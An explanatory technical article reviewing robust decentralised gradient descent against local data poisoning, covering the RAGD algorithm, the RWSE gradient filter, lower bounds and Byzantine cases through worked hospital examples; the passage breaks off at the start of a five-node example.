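# Filtering poisoned gradients in fully decentralised optimisation: robust weighted sum estimators and their guarantees

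## Training without a server when some nodes hold corrupted data

Fully decentralised optimisation fits one model to data held by many separate participants, called nodes, without a server to collect the data or direct the work. Each node keeps its own data and its own copy of the model, and exchanges messages only with its neighbours in a network.

Suppose twenty hospitals want a shared classifier that detects a disease in X-ray images. The law forbids them to pool patient records, and no hospital wants another to run a server. Hospital $i$ can measure how badly a candidate model $x$ (a list of $n$ numbers) fits its own records, usually as the average error over those records. This measure is its local function $f_i(x)$. With $p$ hospitals, the aim is to find the model $x^*$ that minimises the sum

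$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{p} f_i(x).$$

If an attacker swaps the labels on the images at two of the hospitals, the software there still runs as designed, but it computes on bad data, and the results it sends out pull every hospital's model the wrong way. *Decentralized Optimization Resilient Against Local Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2024) proposes resilient averaging gradient descent (RAGD) for this situation. Each node uses a filter, robust weighted sum estimation (RWSE), to discard outlying contributions from its neighbours and average the rest. An earlier conference paper, *Decentralized Learning Robust to Data Poisoning Attacks* (Mao, Data and colleagues, 2022), treats a narrower class of objectives.

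### Descending together by exchanging messages

The gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ is a vector that points in the direction in which $f_i$ rises fastest at $x$. Gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A server could add up the nodes' gradients before each step. Without a server, the nodes must take these steps while keeping their copies of the model from drifting apart.

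In each update of the standard protocol, every node replaces its model with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' models, then takes a gradient step on its local function. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) reviews this protocol before showing how it can be attacked. Node $j$ gives the mixing weight $a_{ij}$ to what it receives from node $i$. This weight is positive if a link runs from $i$ to $j$ and zero otherwise, and every node counts as its own neighbour.

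The weights form a matrix, and most of the theory assumes this matrix is doubly stochastic, meaning that every column and every row sums to 1. Column $j$ summing to 1 means that node $j$ computes a proper average, and row $i$ summing to 1 means that node $i$ has a total influence of 1 on the network, the same as every other node.

Suppose three hospitals are connected in a line, A–B–C. Each link has weight 1/3 in both directions, B gives its own model weight 1/3, and A and C give theirs 2/3. If their models are the numbers 0, 3 and 9, one round of mixing changes them to 1, 4 and 7, which are closer together but still have mean 4. If each hospital instead gave equal weight to its own model and each neighbour's, A and C would use weights of 1/2 and 1/2, and the mean would fall to about 3.8. Over a long run, B's records would then count one and a half times as much as A's, because B has more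 neighbours. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove more generally that with fixed weights that are not doubly stochastic, the nodes can end up minimising an unequally weighted sum of the $f_i$. With doubly stochastic weights, a connected network, convex functions with bounded slopes and suitably shrinking steps, every node reaches the same minimiser of $f$.

### What the adversary can do

Mao and colleagues assume an omniscient adversary, which knows the network, all the local functions and the algorithm. Before the run starts, it may replace the local function of any node in some set $S_b$ with any other function that has a gradient. The new functions then stay fixed, and the poisoned nodes follow the protocol. They mix models correctly, compute the gradient of the wrong function correctly, and send the same result to all their neighbours.

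Most earlier work assumes a stronger adversary, the Byzantine node, which can send arbitrary messages, send different ones to different neighbours, and change its behaviour during the run. Sundaram and Gharesifard show that if a single node whose messages can reach all the others keeps its model fixed at some value $\bar{x}$, every other node running the standard protocol drifts to $\bar{x}$. A poisoned node cannot do this because it keeps averaging models as the other nodes do. RAGD can therefore leave the exchanged models unfiltered and filter only the gradients.

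The two adversaries differ less in the gradients they can produce than their definitions suggest. An omniscient attacker limited to corrupting data could simulate the entire run in advance, then design a function with whatever slope it wants at each point along the path. It still can't send different values to different neighbours or react to something it failed to foresee. The model therefore fits tampered records, mislabelled images or a miscalibrated scanner, but is poorly suited to a hospital whose machines an intruder controls.

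Corruption here is defined by node, so every sample at a poisoned node may be bad and every sample elsewhere is clean. A large separate literature assumes instead that some fraction of the *samples* in a dataset is bad. Defining corruption by node lets a node discard a neighbour's whole contribution, but the guarantees then depend on how the bad data is spread. If an attacker altered 5% of the records at each of the twenty hospitals, every node would be poisoned and the theory would give no guarantee, whereas the same number of bad records at one hospital would be an easy case.

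### The assumptions, and what they rule out

Mao and colleagues assume a fixed, connected network with doubly stochastic weights. They then limit the adversary by weight rather than by headcount. The contaminated weight $\varepsilon$ is a number below 1/2, known to all nodes, such that

$$\sum_{i \in S_b} a_{ij} \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every node } j.$$

For example, if a hospital hears from five sources (itself included) and weights them equally, one poisoned source contributes 0.2 of the total weight and two contribute 0.4. Three would contribute 0.6, which would break the assumption.

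The condition must also hold at poisoned nodes, because they run the filter too and their models feed into the network's average. The sum includes the weight that a node gives to itself, so a poisoned node $j$ must have $a_{jj} \le \varepsilon$. The weights in the three-hospital line above work for ordinary averaging, and they meet this condition with $\varepsilon = 1/3$ if B is poisoned. If A is poisoned, however, no admissible $\varepsilon$ exists, because A gives itself a weight of 2/3. When it isn't known in advance which nodes will be poisoned, every self-weight must therefore be below 1/2.

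Double stochasticity turns this local condition into a global one. Add up the contaminated weight over all receiving nodes. Each poisoned node's row sums to 1, so the total is just the number of poisoned nodes:

$$|S_b| = \sum_{i \in S_b} \sum_{j=1}^{p} a_{ij} = \sum_{j=1}^{p} \sum_{i \in S_b} a_{ij} \le p\,\varepsilon.$$

The poisoned share of the whole network is therefore at most $\varepsilon$, but a small poisoned share does not guarantee a small $\varepsilon$. Suppose twenty hospitals form a ring, and each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of its two neighbours. A single poisoned hospital is 5% of the network but raises $\varepsilon$ to 1/3, and two poisoned hospitals side by side raise the contaminated weight to 2/3. Mao and colleagues describe their algorithm as tolerating attacks on up to half of the nodes. A fully connected network with equal weights gets close to that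 figure, but the ring can never tolerate more than six poisoned hospitals, and only if they are well spread out.

The second limit concerns the data. The gradient dissimilarity $\kappa$ is the largest distance between the uncorrupted gradients of any two nodes at the same point:

$$\|\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x)\| \le \kappa \quad \text{for all } i, j \text{ and all } x \text{ in the working region.}$$

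If $f_i(x) = (x - m_i)^2$, where $m_i$ is the value that hospital $i$ would choose on its own, then two gradients differ by $2|m_i - m_j|$ everywhere, and hospitals whose preferred values span 3 units have $\kappa = 6$. The restriction to a working region matters because the gradients of some functions, such as $x^2$ and $2x^2$, differ by $2|x|$, which no constant can bound on the whole line. The bound also applies to the functions that the poisoned nodes held before the attack. Those functions are lost, and we can infer something about them only because $\kappa$ limits how much their gradients differ from those of the remaining functions.

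The remaining assumptions are the usual ones for gradient methods.

- A function is $L$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. $x^2$ is smooth with $L = 2$; $x^4$ is not smooth on the whole line, because its slope changes ever faster.
- A function is $\nu$-strongly convex if it rises above each of its tangents by at least $\tfrac{\nu}{2}$ times the squared distance from the point of contact. $x^2$ qualifies with $\nu = 2$, while $x^4$ is convex but too flat near zero.
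- A function satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality if $\tfrac12\|\nabla f(x)\|^2 \ge \mu\,(f(x) - f(x^*))$ for some $\mu > 0$, so that the slope can vanish only at the minimum value. $x^2 + 3\sin^2 x$ satisfies it without being convex.

RAGD requires each hospital's local function to be smooth, but only the sum $f$ has to be strongly convex or satisfy the PL inequality. Every strongly convex function satisfies the PL inequality with $\mu = \nu$, but a function that satisfies the PL inequality without being strongly convex may have many minimisers.

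Mao and colleagues test RAGD on logistic regression, a standard two-class classifier, with images of handwritten digits, and they treat this problem as strongly convex. Strictly, it is strongly convex only if one adds a regularising term (a penalty on large parameters), because some pixels are blank in every image and changing the parameters attached to those pixels does not change the loss.

### Why nobody can recover the exact minimiser

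Take four fully connected hospitals with equal weights, and let the model be a single number. The functions in use during the run are

$$(x+1)^2,\quad x^2,\quad x^2,\quad (x-1)^2.$$

If there was no attack and the fourth hospital just has unusual patients, the right answer is the mean of the four preferred values $-1, 0, 0, 1$, which is 0. If an attacker replaced the fourth hospital's original function, $(x+1)^2$, the right answer is the mean of $-1, 0, 0, -1$, which is $-1/2$. Every message in the network is the same in both cases, so any given algorithm gives the same output in both, and that output is off by at least 1/4 in one of them.

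Both situations satisfy the assumptions with $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $\kappa = 4$, so the unavoidable error here equals $\varepsilon\kappa/4$. The same construction with more nodes gives the same expression. For functions like these, the best any filter could achieve is therefore an error proportional to $\varepsilon\kappa$, and the size of the constant factor remains an open question.

The classical version of the argument is in Su and Vaidya's *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015), whose proof uses the same functions up to added constants. The goal there is to find the minimiser over the honest nodes only, which is $-1/3$ if the fourth node is bad and $+1/3$ if the first is. The two middle nodes see the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same answer in both. Su and Vaidya state the theorem for Byzantine nodes, but the bad nodes in their proof follow the algorithm on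 a misleading function. In effect, this is data poisoning, so the theorem also holds for that weaker adversary.

If nothing limits how different the honest functions may be, a malicious node posing as an honest one can move the result arbitrarily far. *Consensus-Based Distributed Optimization with Malicious Nodes*, by Sundaram and Gharesifard, sketches how. The node picks the value at which it wants everyone to end up, chooses a function that puts the minimum of the sum there, and takes part as if that function were its own. Suppose three hospitals hold $x^2$ and the attacker wants the answer 10. It gives the fourth hospital $(x-40)^2$, and the sum has its minimum at 10. No test can expose the deception, since a hospital could legitimately have held that function. Any algorithm that always finds the exact optimum when every node is honest can therefore be steered to any value by a single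 malicious node. A finite $\kappa$ breaks the attack because a function like $(x-40)^2$ can then be recognised as one no honest node could hold.

Exact recovery becomes possible when the functions overlap enough. If all the hospitals' data come from the same source, each can find $x^*$ alone and needs its neighbours only for speed. Su and Vaidya (2015), in Part II of *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization*, study an intermediate case in which each node's function is a combination of input functions from a shared set, and redundancy in where those inputs have their minima makes up for the missing honest information. Hospitals with different patient populations can't rely on either a common data source or this redundancy.

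### Two different targets

The example with four hospitals used two definitions of the right answer. Mao and colleagues aim for the minimiser of the sum of all the original functions, including those the adversary later replaced. Most researchers aim for the average over unpoisoned nodes only. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) explains that honest nodes may never learn anything about faulty nodes' functions, so a target that includes those functions seems unattainable.

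The appropriate target depends on how the data was corrupted. If someone tampered with a real hospital's records, its patients still matter, and the sum over all hospitals, which is what they originally wanted, remains the sensible target. If the "hospital" is a fake account, it never had an original function, so only the average over unpoisoned nodes is meaningful.

The choice of target has only a limited effect on how the results should be judged. Averaged over nodes, the gradients of the two objectives differ by at most $\varepsilon\kappa$ at any point, because the objectives differ only in the terms of a share of at most $\varepsilon$ of the nodes, whose original gradients lie within $\kappa$ of the other nodes' gradients. If $f$ is $\nu$-strongly convex, the two minimisers are then at most $p\varepsilon\kappa/\nu$ apart. In the case where the fourth hospital originally held $(x+1)^2$,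 they are $-1/2$ and $-1/3$. The gap between the minimisers is of the same order as the error that no algorithm can avoid, so a bound for one target also holds for the other with a somewhat larger constant. Comparing the constants of two papers with different targets is therefore not very informative.

### What the early Byzantine results guarantee

Su and Vaidya showed that the nodes cannot minimise the plain average of the honest nodes' objectives, so they used a weighted average instead. Their nodes agree on a minimiser of $\sum_i \alpha_i f_i$, where $f_i$ is node $i$'s objective, the sum runs over the honest nodes, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1. They assume a fully connected network of $n$ nodes, at most $b$ of them Byzantine, with $n > 3b$ and a model that is a single number. Roughly, the method looks for a point where the slopes balance after each node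 has discarded the $b$ largest positive and the $b$ largest negative ones.

If $h$ nodes are honest, no algorithm can guarantee that more than $h - b$ of their weights are non-zero, and Su and Vaidya's methods reach that limit. With ten nodes of which three are Byzantine, at least four honest nodes get a weight of about 1/8 or so each, but the other three may get none. This is because a filter that can discard three Byzantine nodes can also discard three honest nodes with unusual data instead. A later algorithm in *Fault-Tolerant Multi-Agent Optimization* (2015) is much less demanding to run, since each node sends only its current estimate and the gradient at that estimate once per iteration.

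Sundaram and Gharesifard studied networks in which each node receives models from only some of the others. In their local filtering scheme, a node takes its neighbours' models (again single numbers), drops up to $F$ of the highest above its own and up to $F$ of the lowest below it, averages the rest and takes a gradient step. If each neighbourhood contains at most $F$ Byzantine nodes and the network is well enough connected, the honest nodes' models converge towards each other and end up between the smallest and largest of those nodes' local minimisers.

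The value the honest nodes agree on need not settle. In one of Sundaram and Gharesifard's examples, three honest nodes hold $x^2$, a fourth holds $(x-9)^2$, and a single malicious node keeps all four swinging between two values forever by alternately matching the majority and sending a new extreme value. A large network does not by itself make the answer accurate. Sundaram and Gharesifard describe a family of networks of growing size in which a quarter of the nodes are placed so that each node outside that group hears from only one of them. Suppose the nodes in the group are honest and have their minimiser at $b$, while all the others have theirs at $a$. Any algorithm guaranteed to stay between the honest minimisers must output $a$, because the whole group could be malicious and each outside node would still hear from only one malicious node. The answer is then off by at least a quarter of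 the distance from $a$ to $b$, however many nodes there are.

The guarantee weakens further when there are many parameters. Later work extended these methods to vectors, but as Mao and colleagues point out, the extended methods guarantee only that the nodes agree on a point inside the smallest axis-aligned box containing all the local minimisers. This box can be much larger than the distances between the minimisers. Suppose there are $n$ hospitals and $n$ parameters, and hospital $i$'s local minimiser is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Any two of these vectors are $\sqrt2 \approx 1.4$ apart, but the box has a corner at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, which is $\sqrt{n-1}$ from each of them. For a small image classifier with 785 parameters, that distance is 28. The box is the same size whether the adversary controls a third of the nodes or one in a thousand.

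If those hospitals have the functions $\|x - m_i\|^2$, where $m_i$ is the preferred vector, then $\kappa = 2\sqrt2$ for every $n$. RAGD offers a bound in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, so here it doesn't grow with the number of parameters, and it tightens as the contaminated weight falls. This example is favourable, however, because Mao and colleagues note that $\kappa$ generally grows like $\sqrt{n}$. RAGD's bound also doesn't hold against Byzantine nodes, as the box does, so the two aren't directly comparable. Requiring a finite $\kappa$ is less of an extra assumption than it seems, because Sundaram and Gharesifard already assume that no local function has a slope steeper than some constant $L$, and any two such slopes differ by at most $2L$.

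## Averaging the models first, so that gradients can be compared

The gradient dissimilarity $\kappa$ limits how far apart two uncorrupted gradients can be at the same point. This bound is enough when a server coordinates the nodes. *Network Topology and Communication-Computation Tradeoffs in Decentralized Optimization* (Nedić, Olshevsky and Rabbat, 2017) describes a server that keeps the authoritative copy of the model and sends it to every node before each step, so that all the gradients it receives are computed at the same point. Without a server, the nodes' models can differ after the first step even if they start out identical, because nodes with different neighbours combine different sets of gradients. From then on, each node computes its gradient at a different point. RAGD uses most of its messages to bring the models back together before any node computes a gradient.

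### The two loops

Node $j$ takes as input the mixing weights $a_{ij}$ of its incoming links, its (possibly poisoned) function $\tilde f_j$, the contaminated weight $\varepsilon$, the step size $\eta$ and the number of averaging rounds $\tau$. All models start at zero. Node $j$'s model after $k$ rounds of averaging in iteration $t$ is written $x_j^k[t]$. One iteration of Mao and colleagues' pseudocode runs as follows.

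1. For $k = 0, \dots, \tau-1$, node $j$ broadcasts its model, receives its neighbours' models and replaces its own with the weighted average $x_j^{k+1}[t] = \sum_i a_{ij}\,x_i^k[t]$.
2. It computes the gradient $X_j[t] = \nabla \tilde f_j(x_j^\tau[t])$ at the averaged model and broadcasts it.
3. It receives its neighbours' gradients and feeds them to the RWSE filter together with its own gradient and the weights. The filter returns $\hat\mu_j[t]$, an estimate of the weighted average that the original, uncorrupted functions would have given.
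4. It takes one step, $x_j^0[t+1] = x_j^\tau[t] - \eta\,\hat\mu_j[t]$.

The inner loop is the repetition in line 1, and the outer loop repeats all four lines. A node's output is $x_j^\tau[t]$, its model after averaging and before the step.

The only property of the filter needed here is that if the uncorrupted gradients lie within a distance $s$ of one another, the filter's estimate is within $c(\varepsilon)\,s$ of the right weighted average, whatever the poisoned nodes send. The filter constant $c(\varepsilon)$ is about 0.606 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches 1/2.

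In the standard protocol, gradients never leave the node. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a variant in which each node takes its gradient step before it averages. In both versions, a poisoned gradient directly enters the poisoned node's model and spreads from there to the other nodes, so any defence has to filter models. In RAGD, a poisoned node steps along the filtered estimate, like every other node, and its own bad gradient is only one input to its filter. Its model therefore stays about as good as its neighbours' and needs no filtering.

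### Harmless differences between honest gradients

Suppose two hospitals have the same records and the same function $2x^2$, whose slope is $4x$. If one has its model at 0 and the other at 0.5, their gradients are 0 and 2. In a network with $\kappa = 1$, that gap is twice the largest that differences in data could produce, although neither hospital has bad data. A filter that uses only the gradients cannot distinguish this gap from an attack. It may discard an honest gradient, and even if it doesn't, its error bound $c(\varepsilon)\,s$ grows with the spread.

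The averaging loop limits the damage by keeping every pair of models within the disagreement radius $r$. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of all the models, which is then at most $r$ from each of them, and let every original local function be $L_1$-smooth. Going from $x_i$ to $\bar x$, switching functions there, and going on to $x_j$ gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\|\nabla f_i(x_i) - \nabla f_j(x_j)\|
&\le \|\nabla f_i(x_i) - \nabla f_i(\bar x)\| + \|\nabla f_i(\bar x) - \nabla f_j(\bar x)\| + \|\nabla f_j(\bar x) - \nabla f_j(x_j)\| \\
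&\le L_1 r + \kappa + L_1 r \\
&= \kappa + 2L_1 r.
\end{aligned}
$$

Mao and colleagues use this bound throughout. It is slightly looser than necessary, because switching functions at $x_j$ instead of $\bar x$ removes the third term and gives $\kappa + L_1 r$. The calculation doesn't involve the attacker's replacement functions, so they need not be smooth. For a poisoned node, the bound applies to the gradient of its original function at its current model.

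### How fast the models come together

Mao and colleagues prove two facts about the inner loop. The first is that averaging leaves the mean of the models unchanged. Each row of the weight matrix sums to 1, so

$$\sum_j x_j^{k+1} = \sum_i x_i^k \sum_j a_{ij} = \sum_i x_i^k.$$

The mean therefore moves only when the nodes take gradient steps, and no number of averaging rounds can undo their progress.

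The second fact is that disagreement shrinks geometrically. If $d^k[t]$ is the largest distance between any two models after $k$ rounds, there are constants $a > 0$ and $0 < \rho < 1$, which depend only on the network, such that

$$d^\tau[t] \le a\,\rho^\tau\, d^0[t].$$

In the earlier line of three hospitals, whose models were 0, 3 and 9, the largest distance between two models falls from 9 to 6, then to 4, then to about 2.7, a factor of $\rho = 2/3$ each time. In general, Nedić and colleagues show that each round multiplies the square root of the summed squared distances from the mean by at most the second-largest singular value of the weight matrix (for symmetric weights, the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value). That value can serve as $\rho$, and it is below 1 in a connected network where every node gives itself some weight. Without that self-weight, the models may never converge.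 For example, two nodes that give all their weight to each other swap models forever.

The constant $a$ appears because the lemma bounds the largest gap between two nodes, which can at first shrink more slowly than the total deviation. For symmetric weights, the proof by Mao and colleagues gives $a = p$, the number of nodes. Bounding the total deviation directly improves this to $\sqrt{p-1}$, because the squared distances from the mean sum to at most $\tfrac{p-1}{2}$ times the squared largest gap. For twenty nodes, this lowers $a$ from 20 to about 4.4.

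### The number of rounds per gradient step

Each gradient step pushes the models apart again, so the inner loop has to shrink the disagreement by at least as much as the step increased it. Suppose the models are within $r$ of one another when the nodes compute their gradients. The uncorrupted gradients then have a spread of at most $\kappa + 2L_1r$, and so do any two weighted averages of them. Each node's filter adds an error of at most $c(\varepsilon)(\kappa + 2L_1r)$. Two nodes' estimates can therefore differ by the spread itself plus one filter error at each end, and after the step

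$$d^0[t+1] \le r + \eta(\kappa + 2L_1r)\bigl(1 + 2c(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

After $\tau$ rounds of averaging, the disagreement is at most $a\rho^\tau$ times this. Requiring the result to be no larger than $r$ gives the number of rounds that suffices:

$$\tau_0 = \log_{1/\rho} \frac{a\bigl(r + \eta(\kappa + 2L_1r)(1 + 2c(\varepsilon))\bigr)}{r}.$$

The nodes round this up to a whole number. They all start from the same model, so their disagreement is zero at the first gradient computation, and by induction it is at most $r$ at every later one.

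Suppose $\kappa = 1$, $L_1 = 4$, $\eta = 0.25$, $r = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, in a network with $\rho = 0.5$ and $a = 20$. The gradient spread is at most $1 + 2 \times 4 \times 0.01 = 1.08$. One step can add up to $0.25 \times 1.08 \times 2.21 \approx 0.60$ to the disagreement, bringing it to about 0.61, roughly 60 times the permitted radius. Once the factor $a$ is included, repeated halving has to offset a factor of about 1,215. Ten halvings give 1,024 and eleven give 2,048, so the network needs 11 rounds of averaging per gradient step. The sharper value of $a$ reduces this to 9. Mao and colleagues omit the $2\varepsilon$ term from $c(\varepsilon)$ when they reuse the filter's error bound in this part of the proof, which would give 10 rounds instead of 11.

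The radius $r$ is a free choice, and because it sits inside a logarithm, a small value is cheap. With the other numbers as above:

| Disagreement radius $r$ | Bound on the honest spread, $\kappa + 2L_1r$ | Averaging rounds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 0.01 | 1.08 | 11 |
| 0.001 | 1.008 | 14 |

Reducing $r$ from 0.1 to 0.01 takes three rounds and lowers the filter's error bound by 40%. The next three rounds lower it by less than 7%, because almost all of the remaining spread comes from real differences between the nodes' data, which averaging the models does not reduce. A sensible $r$ makes $2L_1r$ small compared with $\kappa$. The final error bound also contains $r$ in two other places, which is another reason not to choose a large value.

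### What the rounds cost, and on which networks

At each step, a RAGD node broadcasts $\tau$ models and one gradient, each a list of $n$ numbers, whereas a node in the standard protocol broadcasts one model. In the example, RAGD produces twelve times the traffic. Mao and colleagues used twenty nodes, $r = 0.05$ and $\tau = 10$ in their experiment with handwritten digits. The accuracy settled after about 400 iterations, by which time each node had made about 4,400 broadcasts. They don't report $\rho$ for that network, but their step size was one millionth, which is so small that it hardly separates the models, so $\tau_0$ stays close to $\log_{1/\rho} a$. With $a = 20$, ten rounds are then enough if $\rho$ is below about 0.74.

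Small steps are the usual substitute for extra communication rounds. With one round per step, the disagreement settles at a level proportional to the step size. Peng and colleagues use this in their analysis by setting the step to $1/\sqrt K$ for a run of $K$ iterations, so that the bound on the squared disagreement falls like $1/K$. This requires more gradient computations. Like RAGD, the algorithm in *RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) runs several communication rounds before each gradient step, to save computation for a given amount of communication. In the paper's experiments, more rounds per step could also speed up convergence. So RAGD's schedule isn't necessarily wasteful where gradients take a lot of computation and links are fast, but it probably is for a large model on slow links.

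How many rounds the nodes need depends mostly on the network. Nedić and colleagues list how the number of rounds needed to shrink the disagreement by a fixed factor grows with the number of nodes $n$. It grows like $n^2$ on a chain and like $n$ on a two-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. It doesn't grow on a fully connected network or on expanders, which are networks that spread information quickly despite having few links.

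The earlier ring of twenty hospitals, with weights of 1/3, has $\rho \approx 0.967$. A single poisoned hospital raises $\varepsilon$ to 1/3 and $c(\varepsilon)$ to about 5.7. With the example's other values unchanged, $\tau_0$ is 266 rounds per gradient step. If the twenty hospitals are fully connected and use equal weights, one round makes all the models identical.

The ring could not have $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weights that receivers give a poisoned node's messages add up to 1, and no receiver may give them more than $\varepsilon$, so the node must have at least $1/\varepsilon$ receivers, counting itself. A small contaminated weight therefore requires well-connected nodes. Good connections usually make averaging fast too, though averaging would still be slow across two dense clusters joined by a single link.

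Nedić and colleagues give rates for a standard set of weights that nodes can compute from how many links their neighbours have. Under this scheme, each node's weight on itself is at least 1/2. RAGD's filter can't use such weights, because a poisoned node must give itself less than 1/2. But the convergence proof doesn't require the two loops to share weights, so the nodes could average with one doubly stochastic matrix and filter with another, as long as the second meets the condition on $\varepsilon$.

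Nodes on long, thin networks can also speed up averaging by extrapolating from their last two averages, provided they roughly know the number of nodes, $n$. The number of rounds then grows only in proportion to $n$ on any connected network with two-way links. The method leaves the mean unchanged, so it would fit into RAGD. However, the constants in its proven bound are weak, and on a ring with weights of 1/3 the bound improves on plain averaging only above about 240 nodes.

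### A node that lies while averaging

Everything above relies on every node, including the poisoned ones, running line 1 of the algorithm correctly, which a Byzantine node may not do. Suppose four fully connected hospitals use equal weights and all originally held the function $x^2$, so the right answer is 0. The fourth reports the model 100 in every round, whatever it receives. The models at the three honest hospitals move from 0 to 25 after one round of averaging, to about 44 after two, and to about 96 after eleven.

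Now suppose their gradient filters work perfectly. The convergence theorem prescribes a step size of 0.5 here, which takes the honest hospitals exactly to the minimum at 0 in a single step. The next eleven rounds bring them back to 96, and they output that value. The filter doesn't help because the false information never passes through it. Adding rounds increases the error, because each one moves the honest models a quarter of the remaining distance towards the liar's value.

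Sundaram and Gharesifard, who proved the corresponding result for the standard protocol, acknowledge that nodes might detect a neighbour whose model never moves. A more careful attacker could add a small amount to its model in each round, which would shift the network's mean $\tau$ times between gradient steps. It could also send a high value to some neighbours and a low one to others. The honest models would then fail to agree, the bound $\kappa + 2L_1r$ would no longer hold, and honest nodes' filters would treat one another's gradients as outliers. RAGD's decentralised guarantee therefore covers poisoned nodes but not Byzantine ones, and Mao and colleagues state that all nodes must follow the averaging rules.

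The obvious fix is to filter the models as well. In every communication round of RESIST, each node drops the highest and lowest values it receives for each parameter before averaging. Fang and colleagues designed this for attackers who alter messages on the links between nodes and may switch links over time. They treat a Byzantine node as the special case in which the attacked links stay the same. But trimmed averaging does not preserve the mean. When the nodes' functions differ, the resulting drift adds an error term that RAGD's exact averaging does not have.

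### Why a server restores the guarantee

Mao and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method withstands Byzantine nodes if there is a server. In the conference version, the server collects the gradients $X_1, \dots, X_p$ from all the nodes, runs the RWSE filter with equal weights $1/p$ and sends the result back, and every node takes the same step. The nodes have no separate models to reconcile, so the averaging loop is unnecessary and $r = 0$. A Byzantine node can influence the others only through the gradient it reports. The filter's error bound holds at every step whatever that gradient is, so it covers an attacker who adapts during the run as well as one who follows a fixed function. The attacker also cannot send different gradients to different nodes, because only the server receives them. The claim is therefore sound as long as fewer than half of the nodes are Byzantine and the server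 is honest and stays online.

The same reasoning covers one case without a server, though Mao and colleagues don't discuss it. If the network is fully connected with equal weights, and something guarantees that every node receives the same message from a given sender, then all honest nodes feed identical gradients to identical filters. If they also break ties in the filter the same way, their models stay identical, and they can skip the averaging loop, which a lying node could otherwise exploit. In any sparser network, honest nodes receive different sets of gradients, so they still have to average their models.

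## The robust weighted sum estimator, step by step

After the averaging rounds, each RAGD node has one gradient from every neighbour and one of its own. Some of them may be poisoned, and the node can't tell which. Let $a_i$ be the weight the node gives to sender $i$ (the receiver's index is dropped, since only one node is involved), let $X_i$ be the vector that $i$ sent, and let $\nabla f_i$ be the gradient of $i$'s original function. The node wants the weighted mean that the original functions would have given:

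$$\mu = \sum_i a_i \nabla f_i.$$

The vector $X_i$ equals $\nabla f_i$ if the sender is unpoisoned and can be anything if it is poisoned. We assume for now that all the models coincide, so any two of the original gradients are at most $\kappa$ apart. In an actual run the models differ slightly, and $\kappa + 2L_1r$ replaces $\kappa$ everywhere below.

### The procedure

RWSE takes the vectors, their weights and the contaminated weight $\varepsilon$. It begins by keeping every vector, so the kept weight is 1.

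1. While the kept weight is greater than $1-\varepsilon$, find the two kept vectors that are farthest apart, $X_i$ and $X_h$. If several pairs tie, any of them will do.
2. Compute the weighted total distance from each of the two to all the kept vectors, $s_i = \sum_z a_z\|X_i - X_z\|$ and $s_h = \sum_z a_z\|X_h - X_z\|$.
3. Drop the vector with the larger total, subtract its weight from the kept weight, and go back to line 1.
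4. When the loop has ended, restore the last dropped vector if its weight is greater than $\varepsilon$.
5. Output the weighted mean of the kept vectors, $\hat\mu = \frac{1}{g_e}\sum_{i \in V_e} a_i X_i$, where $V_e$ is the final set of kept vectors and $g_e$ is their total weight.

Two honest gradients are never more than $\kappa$ apart, so if the farthest pair exceeds that distance, at least one of the two is poisoned. The filter drops the one with the larger total. Honest vectors carry at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the weight and lie close together, so a vector far from all of them has the larger total. If the farthest pair is within $\kappa$, all the kept vectors are within $\kappa$ of one another, and it matters much less which one the filter drops.

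The filter does not use the value of $\kappa$. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) makes this kind of restriction part of its definition of a robust aggregator (any rule that replaces the plain mean to limit the influence of bad vectors), because the spread of the honest gradients keeps changing during training, while the share of bad nodes does not.

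The loop has to drop a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ to ensure that no poison is left if everything it dropped was poisoned. The restoring step prevents it from dropping far too much. The poisoned vectors together weigh at most $\varepsilon$, so a single vector that weighs more than $\varepsilon$ must be honest and can safely be restored. Dropping such a vector ends the loop, since it pulls the kept weight below $1-\varepsilon$, so it is always the last one dropped and line 4 always restores it.

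Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the gradients are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The vector at 0 has a total of 0.6 and each of the others has 0.4, so the filter drops the vector at 0, which has the largest weight. Line 4 then restores it, so the output is 0.6, the plain weighted mean, instead of 1.

If the last dropped vector weighs $\varepsilon$ or less, it stays out. The kept weight was above $1-\varepsilon$ before that drop, so it is still above $1-2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, for example, the filter might drop a total weight of 0.19 and then a vector of weight 0.2, which leaves 0.61. The filter therefore always keeps at least $1-2\varepsilon$ of the weight.

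When $p$ vectors have equal weights, the filter drops $\varepsilon p$ of them, rounded up to a whole number. If $\varepsilon p is already whole, the filter keeps a weight of exactly $1-\varepsilon$. With five equal weights and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, it drops two vectors, although the assumption allows only one to be poisoned. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 is better in that case.

### One run with five nodes

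Take five fully connected nodes with weights of 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Their true gradients are 0, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.5, so $\kappa = 1$, and the right answer is their mean, 0.46. An attacker has altered the fifth node's data so that it sends 10 instead of 0.5.

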